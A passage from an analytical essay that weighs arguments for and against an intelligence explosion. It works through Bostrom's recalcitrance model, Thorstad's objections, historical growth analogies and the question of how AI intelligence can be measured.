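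Thorstad is less fair to the argument about general reasoning. Bostrom describes an AI that has a specialised subsystem and a general one, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. Say the specialised subsystem scores 100 and never improves, while the general one starts at 10 and doubles every year. The AI's overall performance is flat for a little over three years, then suddenly begins to double every year. Anyone who had measured only overall performance would think that recalcitrance had plummeted. Thorstad takes Bostrom to be making a less specific suggestion, that AI systems will use their general reasoning to improve themselves.

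This mechanism is real, but it isn't enough to support Bostrom's case for a fast take-off. The general part in the example was doubling every year all along, so the example shows how a period of growth could take people by surprise, but not why growth would speed up.

Bostrom quotes a related point from Eliezer Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost next to each other, although people think of them as opposite ends. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady pace would look stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range in perhaps a month. Again, the steady pace is an assumption. Bostrom adds that it will "almost certainly" be harder to build a machine as smart as the village idiot than to improve it until it is much smarter than any human. This claim is much stronger than the others, and the narrow human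 range doesn't establish it, because a short distance can still be difficult to cross.

Elsewhere Bostrom mostly writes about what could happen. He says it is difficult to predict how hard it will be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level AI. Thorstad's criticism therefore does little to undermine the individual scenarios, which Bostrom offers as possibilities, and more to undermine the conclusion that a slow take-off is improbable. We can't tell how likely recalcitrance is to be low from a list of ways it might be low, especially without a matching list of ways it might be high.

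### The crossover

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* concludes that if content and hardware provide only one-off gains, the case for rapid growth has to rest mainly on effort. Bostrom does put a lot of weight on effort. He argues that a fast take-off is possible even if recalcitrance is constant or increases moderately, provided that optimization power grows quickly enough.

Bostrom divides the effort to improve a system into three sources: the system itself, the project's staff, and the rest of the world. When the system is at the human level, the staff and the outside world still contribute most of the effort. Their effort is likely to grow as the system begins to look promising, because researchers work harder, new people join, and investors pay for more computers.

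The crossover is the point at which the system does more to improve itself than everyone else combined. After that, the effort going into its improvement rises in proportion to its capability. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to any fixed positive power of intelligence, growth is hyperbolic. If recalcitrance rises, growth is slower than exponential, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

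Bostrom says the doubling time might be seconds if the improvements are in software or come from absorbing existing content and hardware. It would be longer if each improvement required people or machines to build something. He gives no calculation to support the figure of seconds, although much depends on it.

Bostrom also doesn't say how far above the human level the crossover lies. A machine at his human baseline can do the work of one adult. If its project employs a thousand researchers of similar ability, one machine adds 0.1% to their effort. If the project can run a thousand copies, and the copies are as good at AI research as the staff, the machines match the staff's effort immediately. So the gap between human-level AI and the crossover could be large or nonexistent, depending on how much the software costs to run.

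The commenter in *Superintelligence 6* finds this part of the argument too qualitative. Effort on all kinds of projects increases all the time, but those projects don't usually become the main source of their own improvement. Bostrom can fairly answer that most projects don't produce researchers. But he still needs to show that within months or years the machines would contribute more to their own improvement than a growing human effort. The observation that success attracts investment doesn't show this.

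### Eighteen months to infinity

To illustrate what happens after the crossover, Bostrom supposes that people supply a constant amount of effort, c, and that the system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units of intelligence as the one before, yet takes the same effort. The effort per unit must therefore halve whenever I doubles, which means that recalcitrance is 1/I. Writing dI/dt for the rate at which I rises:

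dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI

At this stage the system's own contribution is too small to matter. Bostrom assumes that its contribution equals I, so the crossover comes when I has risen to c and the total effort has doubled. If recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way, the equation becomes:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

It is easier to solve if we measure intelligence in multiples of its level at the crossover, so that I starts at 1:

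dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

Here k is ln 2 ÷ 18, or about 3.9% a month, the rate at which something doubles every 18 months. With t as the number of months since the crossover, the solution is:

I ÷ (1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

Both sides of the equation equal ½ at the start. Intelligence has doubled after about 7.5 months, when both sides equal ⅔, and has risen a thousandfold after 17.97 months, when they equal 1000/1001. At 18 months the right-hand side reaches 1. No finite value of I makes the left-hand side equal 1, so intelligence is infinite.

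Bostrom gives the same figures, except that he puts the thousandfold rise at 17.9 months, which is slightly too early. At that point, the system is only about 260 times as intelligent as it was at the crossover. It reaches a thousand times about two days later, and infinity about 19 hours after that. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it shows how steep the curve becomes.

Even this trajectory is a moderate take-off by Bostrom's definition, since it lasts a year and a half. He says it is only an illustration, and that the pattern would break down as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. His only general conclusion from it is that feedback after the crossover tends to speed up the take-off, which is hard to dispute. The dramatic result depends on the further assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/I, for which he appeals to the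 history of computing.

### Did recalcitrance fall under Moore's law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom says that doubling capacity every 18 months would be roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad objects that chip capacity is not intelligence, and that the effort spent improving chips was not constant. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that research effort on semiconductors rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while the pace of doubling stayed about the same. Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising, and that of intelligence even more so, in which case Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

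Thorstad is right that effort was not constant. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that Moore's law has not delivered such rapid growth once one controls for rising inputs. He suggests that with software included, a doubling every 18 months per unit of input "may be more historically plausible", but he gives no figures. Thorstad does not address this note in his objection.

However, Thorstad's conclusion about recalcitrance doesn't follow. He defines recalcitrance, as Bostrom does, as the effort needed for one more unit. The eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed for a doubling, and a doubling in 2014 added vastly more transistors than a doubling in 1971. Neither Thorstad nor Bloom and colleagues convert the figures into Bostrom's terms, but the arithmetic is short:

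- Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million.
- Because the percentage growth rate was steady, the number of transistors that each year's research added also rose about three millionfold.
- Effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000.
- Eighteen is roughly three million to the power 0.2. Effort therefore rose roughly as I^0.2, and recalcitrance fell roughly as I^−0.8, where I is now the number of transistors.

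This is close to Bostrom's 1/I, or I^−1, and it doesn't depend much on how one measures effort. If one counts only Intel's research, effort rose 347-fold, and recalcitrance still falls roughly as I^−0.6.

The rise in effort still mattered a great deal. With recalcitrance falling as I^−0.8 and effort stuck at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown more slowly than exponentially, rising about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three millionfold. After the crossover, however, effort would not be constant. If it rises in proportion to I, the rate of change is proportional to I × I^0.8, or I^1.8. The exponent is above 1, so growth is still hyperbolic.

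The table below repeats Bostrom's illustration with different assumptions about recalcitrance. In every row, the system is improving at the same rate as it passes the crossover, and outside effort stays constant.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold rise | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 17.97 months | 18 months |
| Falls as I^−0.8 (transistor record) | 8 months | about 23.3 months | about 23.5 months |
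| Constant | 10.5 months | about 13½ years | never |
| Rises as the square root of I | 12.7 months | about 129 years | never |

Correcting Bostrom's mistake about effort therefore delays infinity by less than six months. A commenter on *Summary* makes the general point that improvement can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last, provided that the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty. The table also shows that the time to the first doubling is a poor guide to later growth. It differs by only about five months between the fastest and slowest cases, while the time to a thousandfold rise differs by more than a century.

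Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer, because the calculation concerns transistors and Bostrom's conclusion concerns intelligence. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, the same history looks far less explosive. But feedback through hardware depends on how much research AI systems can do with better chips. Over those 43 years, chips improved three millionfold, and an eighteenfold increase in research effort was enough to keep growth exponential. If chips three million times better let AI systems do more than eighteen times as much chip research, and that relationship holds as chips keep improving, growth is faster than exponential. This requires much less than research rising in proportion to chip performance, but we can't tell from the record of Moore's law whether AI systems would meet the requirement, because humans did the research.

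Research effort also requires more than intelligence. Bloom and colleagues measure it by research spending, which pays for equipment and materials as well as researchers. An AI that became twice as good at designing chips would not automatically have twice as many laboratories to test its designs or factories to make them. Bostrom accepts that growth would take longer if it depended on physical construction. Semiconductors are also a favourable example for a fast take-off, because Bloom and colleagues find that returns diminish much less there than in the economy as a whole.

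The record therefore supports Bostrom's assumption about the direction of recalcitrance, but only in one unusually successful industry. Each doubling there took two years, so the record doesn't support a take-off in hours or days. His argument for a take-off that fast depends on rapid improvement in software, which doesn't require new factories. He says only that software's recalcitrance is harder to assess and "might be even lower" than that of hardware.

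## Do evolution, economic history and past inventions show that an explosion is likely?

Bostrom looked to the history of computer chips for evidence that improvement can get easier over time. Other writers have looked further back, to the evolution of the human brain and the growth of the world economy. Sceptics have answered with examples of growth that seemed explosive and then levelled off. The dispute is about how the return on each improvement changes as improvements accumulate, so these analogies help only if the older process resembles AI improving AI in that respect.

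### From chimpanzees to humans

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more intelligent an AI would become if it used its intelligence to improve itself, for instance by buying more computers or writing better algorithms. Human evolution is one of his main reasons for expecting a large gain. Humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and he thinks they are more than four times as capable in many important ways.

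Yudkowsky also considers the pace of evolution. It took roughly two million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and slightly less to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If the later step had needed ten times as much selection, it would have taken some twenty million years. Evolution is also much slower than human design. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of parts in a day. Humans could never use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much faster than humanity's has been.

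If the comparison holds, modest changes to a mind can greatly increase what it can do, and such changes did not become drastically harder to find as evolution approached the human level. This counts against the view that returns must collapse early.

But brains explain only part of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and spent nearly all of that time without farming. Yudkowsky himself says that essentially unchanged brains produced all the technological progress in recorded history. The gap between a chimpanzee and an astronaut therefore reflects a better brain plus thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. A defender can correctly reply that chimpanzees had the same years and accumulated almost nothing. This suggests that human brains passed a threshold beyond which knowledge builds up from one generation to the next, but a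 species passes such a threshold only once. Like Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person, the example shows one large gain from one difference in ability, and is little evidence about how large the next gain would be.

The argument about pace is weaker still. Yudkowsky calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified", and he worries that *Homo erectus* may look like a natural halfway point only because it is distant enough to have its own name. He has a better argument from brain size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge the brain only until the added benefit no longer outweighs the added energy use. Hominid brains kept growing for millions of years, from which he infers that the benefit of additional brain tissue was rising. But the energy might instead have become easier to get, say because of better food. Even if he is right, natural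 selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved. The record is evidence of how useful a better brain is, but it contains no example of minds redesigning themselves.

### The chain reaction

The word "explosion" suggests a comparison with nuclear fission. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away when k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially when k is above 1. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before he shut the pile down.

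Yudkowsky tells this story but adds that he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He uses it to separate three views about AI:

- If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose the return on work is only its logarithm. An AI that puts a million units of work into itself gets back about 14, and reinvesting those 14 adds practically nothing.
- If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy.
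- If k is well above 1 and each round is short, there is an "intelligence explosion".

The pile also shows that the speed of growth depends heavily on the length of each round. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of fission break down. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the late neutrons appeared. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster than it did with the same k. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like Fermi's pile, while one that can improve itself by rewriting its software is closer to the faster case.

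However, using the comparison as evidence that an explosion is likely assumes the point in dispute, which is whether k would hold steady as machines used up the easy improvements. Fermi's k stayed where he had set it because the pile used up a negligible part of its uranium in 28 minutes. Fermi had also calculated beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody understands the design of minds well enough to make a similar calculation for AI, as Yudkowsky admits.

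### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposes a more general theory, the law of accelerating returns. He argues that progress accelerates because each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. The change from vacuum tubes to transistors is a standard example. If he is right, a sceptic can't expect growth to stop just because a particular method runs out.

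Yudkowsky accepts much of this but rejects how Kurzweil extrapolated from it. Kurzweil had a graph on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him why minds that powerful would improve chips no faster than human engineers had. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of superintelligence. Yudkowsky notes that Kurzweil gave this answer off the cuff in 2001 and may have changed his mind since.

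Yudkowsky makes the good objection that the engineers who produced the trend had brains that ran at a constant speed. If the engineers ran on the chips they were designing, then on the simplest assumptions the doubling time would start at 18 months and halve with each doubling, much as in Chalmers's extreme case. Computing speed would reach infinity after three years. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, but he thinks faster engineers would improve chips faster than the old trend. A mind a million times faster than ours would experience the equivalent of the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be strange if it still needed 18 months to double the speed of a chip.

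The same objection also limits what Yudkowsky can conclude. Once the cause of a trend changes, the trend is no longer reliable evidence for either faster or slower progress, and faster thinking helps only with the parts of research that consist of thinking. He later guessed that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, and who had computers but could run no new physical experiments, might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold.

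### Population, output and ideas

Economic history offers a better-documented case of growth feeding on itself. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of population growth over the past million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) describes this model and builds on it. In Kremer's model, a larger population has more ideas, the ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds a larger population. Income per person stays near subsistence because people turn any surplus into more children. The percentage growth rate therefore rises with the size of the population. In the growth equation introduced earlier, Kremer's estimate corresponds to an exponent p of about 2.2, well above 1, the threshold for hyperbolic growth.

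Roodman fitted a related model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, since 10,000 BCE. He allowed for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. His preferred estimate of p is about 1.55. When the model is projected forward from 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about one in 10^69.

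Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He points out that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics and fits poorly with the steady growth of the United States, where output per person has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820. When he lets growth use up natural resources in his model, output no longer becomes infinite, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a great increase in output.

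This history is relevant to AI because AI could repair Kremer's loop. The loop broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, so extra output no longer produced extra people to have ideas. With AI, a richer economy could instead buy more machines that do research. Yudkowsky describes a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers can do the work of skilled people and the economy doubles in a matter of months.

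This is the strongest argument so far, because it includes both the link that broke and a way AI might restore it. Roodman also finds that growth can accelerate even while research productivity falls, as long as the other inputs to the economy grow along with technology. But the exponents come from very rough estimates of ancient populations and incomes, and they describe a whole economy, in which growth needed land, buildings and people as well as ideas. They aren't estimates of p for software or for a single AI project.

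### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known warning against this kind of reasoning came due last month. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle, which compete harder as they multiply. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its own living conditions and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. It comes to roughly this:

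population = 179 billion ÷ years left until late 2026

The growth is hyperbolic, with p almost exactly 2, so at any date the next doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%, and the estimated date of infinity had a margin of five and a half years either way.

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and wanted people to do something about population growth. The paper called for roughly halving the birth rate.

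That is more or less what happened. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The formula gives about 50 billion people for 2023, but the actual population was about 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs, in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), that the formula failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

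Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the original paper came out. Yet the forecasts of total population stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, and as late as 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The population therefore seemed to follow the curve for some thirty years after the acceleration behind it had stopped. For the same reason, the growth rate of AI ability is a better test of whether progress is still accelerating than the level of ability, which can stay close to an explosive curve long after the cause has gone.

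Growth can also be faster than a fitted curve predicts. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the data up to 2023 and found that the steep hyperbola describes only the years from about 1700 to 2000. A slower curve fits the period before that and would have reached infinity in 3130. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, someone extrapolating the slower curve would have been wrong by about eleven centuries, because the Industrial Revolution had not yet happened.

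Thorstad is right that past hyperbolic growth doesn't justify expecting more of it, but the example doesn't support his claim that improvements get harder to find. People could have kept having large families but chose not to. This looks like what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, and AI companies racing each other have much less reason to hold back than parents do.

### S-curves and first steps

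Thorstad cites the forecaster Theodore Modis, who warns that anyone who projects past acceleration forward may overlook how often growth flattens into an S-shaped logistic curve. The warning is sound in general, but we can't use it to predict when growth will start to flatten, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks exponential. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to show whether the ceiling is a hundred or a thousand times the present level.

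The warning that limited resources will slow growth can also be wrong for a very long time. Yakovenko finds that population grew faster than exponentially for nearly five thousand years, starting in about 3000 BCE. Kurzweil would answer Modis that a new S-curve starts when an old one flattens. That has often happened, but the next one may not arrive in time.

In 2012 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus was attacking the expectation of human-level AI, and progress since 2012 has weakened that use of the argument, but it still applies to growth beyond the human level. If an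 AI improves its own training code by 10%, we can't infer from this alone that the same method will give a hundred more such improvements. The fallacy is only a gap in an argument, though, and growth could still continue by other methods.

### Hanson's faster but shared growth

Hanson also uses economic history, but reaches a different conclusion from Yudkowsky. In a paper from 2000 he modelled the past two million years as a series of exponential growth modes, associated with toolmaking, farming and industry, each much faster than the one before. If the pattern continues, another, faster mode will follow. Roodman reports that Hanson expects its doubling time to be a matter of days, while Yudkowsky cites a prediction of between a month and a year. The forecast extrapolates from only two changes of mode, and the series doesn't show that AI would cause the next one.

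Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008 and again in person in 2011. They disagree mainly about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thinks a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. He summarises Hanson's view roughly as follows, though he notes that Hanson has not confirmed the summary. The world already contains billions of intelligent people who make discoveries and reinvest the results, and this has produced steady exponential growth. One more intelligent agent would add little to the total. As AI became cheaper, it would do a larger share of the world's thinking, and growth would speed up gradually everywhere.

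Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. This suggests that human minds can combine so poorly that one superior mind might outdo very many ordinary ones. But researchers can often divide up their work, which is hard to do when choosing a chess move. And if AIs cooperate better than people do, that benefits an economy full of them as well as a single project.

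Hanson's picture seems closer to how farming and industry spread. It is a serious objection to the idea of one machine taking off alone, but a much weaker one to an intelligence explosion in general, because growth that doubled the economy every month would be explosive however widely people shared it.

### Chollet's case that self-improvement is ordinary

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, went further in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

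Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language later, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and a language of only a few thousand words. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't usually gain exceptional power or solve the world's great problems. Chollet therefore expects that improving the brain alone would achieve little, because the other factors would still limit intelligence.

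Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their environment. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and was far better than any human within three days. It needed experience, as Chollet says all intelligence does, but got it very quickly.

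The example of Go refutes the claim that an explosion is impossible. It is weaker evidence that one is likely, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside it. Some AI research is similar, such as making a program run faster, but other parts require long and expensive training runs.

Chollet also argues that recursive self-improvement is already widespread. Robots help build better robots, investors reinvest their profits, and science produces tools for doing more science. Yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He expects bottlenecks and diminishing returns to keep AI to the same roughly linear pace.

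Yudkowsky can easily answer the general claim that such systems never grow exponentially, because the world economy has. He concedes much more about science, broadly agreeing that recent progress has been linear. He blames badly run institutions and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what it knows. But in 2013 he had also mentioned a rival explanation, that later science is harder, and he offers no measurements to distinguish between them. AI may escape the problem if institutions are to blame, but if scientific problems are getting harder, it will face them too.

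Science is the best of the sceptical comparisons, because a self-improving AI would have to do research. But the feedback was only partial, since better science gave scientists better instruments without giving them better brains or letting them make many copies of the best researchers.

### How far an analogy can go

There are so many examples that each side can choose the ones that support its view, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". He lists about a dozen processes, including chess programs, brain evolution and scientific publishing, and finds that some grew exponentially while others gave much poorer returns. He concludes that no single law of growth fits them all.

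Two familiar pieces of advice about forecasting also conflict here. Psychologists recommend the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases and ignoring your plans. This works well for predicting when you will finish your Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping is much like last year's. The economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern in past data may fail once the conditions that produced it change. Research by machines would change who does the research, how fast they think and how many of them there are, so Lucas's warning carries more weight in this case.

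The analogies are still evidence. If someone initially gives sustained explosive growth a 5% chance, and then decides that the record of evolution and economic growth is twice as likely in a world where such growth is possible as in one where it is not, their estimate should rise to about 9.5%. The right starting estimate is part of the dispute over the burden of proof. At the least, evolution and the long acceleration of the economy show that an explosion is a coherent possibility.

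Evolution, economic history and past inventions cannot show how fast the gains shrink from one generation to the next, and Chalmers's argument depends on that rate. With a first gain of 10%, his argument works if the gains shrink by 2% each time and fails if they shrink by 5%. Fossil skulls and guesses about the population of the Roman Empire are too imprecise to reveal a difference that small. Yudkowsky proposes building causal models instead of choosing between historical curves. These would describe, for example, how chess programs improve with more computing power and more hours of programmers' work. Such a model makes predictions about the past as well as the future, so evidence can count against it.

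## What would it mean for intelligence to grow a thousandfold?

Both a causal model of this kind and the claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold need a measure of intelligence. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel ask how big, long and fast a rise must be to count as an explosion, and set the minimum at a machine with a hundred to a thousand times the general intelligence of a human. There is no agreed way to check whether one mind is a thousand times as intelligent as another, as there is for the number of transistors on a chip.

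Thorstad's fifth objection concerns the gap between growth in hardware and growth in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why intelligence in that sense should make a machine better at designing machines. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, Thorstad argues, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

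### Five fields and their scores

His main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The paper uses records of performance and computing power in five fields to estimate how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points of Elo rating |
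| Go | 246 points of Elo rating |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | Temperature error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale |
| Exploratory offshore drilling by BP | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points, after allowing for oil becoming harder to find |

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise or fall according to their results. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, while their Elo ratings rose by about 38 points a year. In the other fields too, computing power grew exponentially while scores rose roughly in a straight line.

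Some of these estimates are much better than others. The protein figure comes from only five systems, and BP was the only one of four oil companies with usable data. The chess figure comes from much better records, but it probably includes some of the effect of better software, which arrived alongside faster machines. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Kasparov, with far less computing power than the supercomputer that beat him a few years later.

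A bigger problem is that three of the five scales have limits. A forecasting error can't fall below zero, and the protein and drilling scores can't rise above 100. A system that scores 50 out of 100 can at most double its score, however intelligent it becomes. So we can't use these records to judge whether a thousandfold rise in intelligence is possible.

### Elo is a logarithm

Elo has no such limit built in, but Ord points out that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in strength. At 38 points a year, chess programs became about 24% stronger every year, which is enough for a thousandfold rise in 32 years.

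The same improvement can look enormous or modest depending on the scale. At the rate that Thompson and colleagues found, 33 million times the computing power would add about 1,800 Elo points and multiply strength by about 35,000. In 2021 the chess program Stockfish was rated 3,547. Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882, the highest rating any human had reached. If we take the ratings at face value, Stockfish was 23% better than Carlsen by Elo and 46 times as strong. The 23% means very little, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change the predicted result of any game, but it would cut Stockfish's lead to 17%.

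Thorstad's claim that hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially is true if intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, but false for many other kinds of slower-than-proportional growth. In chess, for example, ten times the computing power makes a program about four times as strong, so strength grows roughly as computing power raised to the exponent 0.6. That is slower than proportional growth, as he says, but if computing power grows exponentially, so does strength, at a lower percentage rate.

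Thorstad asks his opponents for measures that show consistent exponential increases, and says that nobody has offered a plausible one. Chess strength, measured by the odds of winning, does show such increases. He could fairly answer that the odds of winning a chess game aren't intelligence, but then Elo ratings aren't either, and he can't use their linear rise as evidence. Ord, who doesn't argue that strength is the correct scale, thinks it is unclear whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially, and that there may be no fact of the matter.

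AI as a whole has the same problem. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year as chips improve, spending on chips rises and algorithms become more efficient. It concludes that AI capabilities might grow linearly as a result, exponentially, or anywhere in between.

### What a logarithm can hide

Some conclusions survive a change of scale. Ord shows that super-exponential growth may no longer be super-exponential when measured on a logarithmic scale, but growth that reaches infinity at a finite date still does.

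Suppose a machine's ability starts at 10 and is squared every year, giving 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This growth is super-exponential. If we instead score the machine by the number of zeros in each figure, its scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The hyperbola from the table of growth rates starts at 1 and reaches infinity after two years. Ability is 20 times its starting level after 1.9 years and a thousand times after 1.998 years. These are rises of only 1.3 and 3 on a score that counts factors of ten. But the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, so this score too passes every finite number before the two years are up.

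The choice between a measure and its logarithm therefore matters when looking for super-exponential growth, but not when looking for signs of growth to infinity. The result is less useful for judging how far an explosion would go, because real growth stops somewhere. If the hyperbola above stopped at a thousand times the starting level, the logarithmic score would stop after gaining three points.

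### Measures that explode by themselves

Other changes of scale can create an infinity where nothing remarkable happens. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, this time becomes infinite, but the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the same effect for AI models doing long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the task, its chance of finishing t steps is p^t. The number of steps it can finish half the time is therefore:

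H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can manage a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% it can manage about 138, and at 99.75% about 277. Each gain in accuracy is half the size of the previous one but doubles the length of task the model can manage. The same progress can therefore look like diminishing returns to a critic who plots accuracy and exponential growth to an enthusiast who plots task length.

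To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. The formula was only approximate, because models made more errors when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this problem, and the best of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps.

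Task length is worth measuring because long tasks are often more valuable than short ones, but the ability to do long tasks does not make a system superintelligent. A pocket calculator can keep a running total almost indefinitely. Ord makes a similar point about the best-known measure of this kind, from the research organisation METR, which gives the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. An infinite result would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test, but the model might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

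Ord extends the warning to computational efficiency, which many growth models use in place of intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that excels in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. Efficiency could then explode while some important abilities stayed below human level.

### Speed, learning and universal tests

Hutter also argued in 2012 that an explosion of speed is not necessarily an explosion of intelligence. He imagined digital minds living in a simulated world on ever faster computers. If the minds and their world speed up together, the minds notice no change in themselves. In the version by Genewein and colleagues, which Hutter co-authored, the minds might observe only that the physical world outside slows down tremendously. Humans outside would see events in the simulation get faster until they could no longer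 follow them. They would then struggle to tell whether the minds were becoming more intelligent or just faster.

In chess, for example, a program on a computer twice as fast can examine twice as many positions before its time runs out, which is worth about 73 Elo points at the rate above. If the chess clock also ran twice as fast, the program would play the same moves as before. Extra speed improves performance only against something that hasn't sped up, such as a human opponent or a deadline. An AI that is faster than its human rivals has that advantage even if it is no more intelligent by Hutter's standard.

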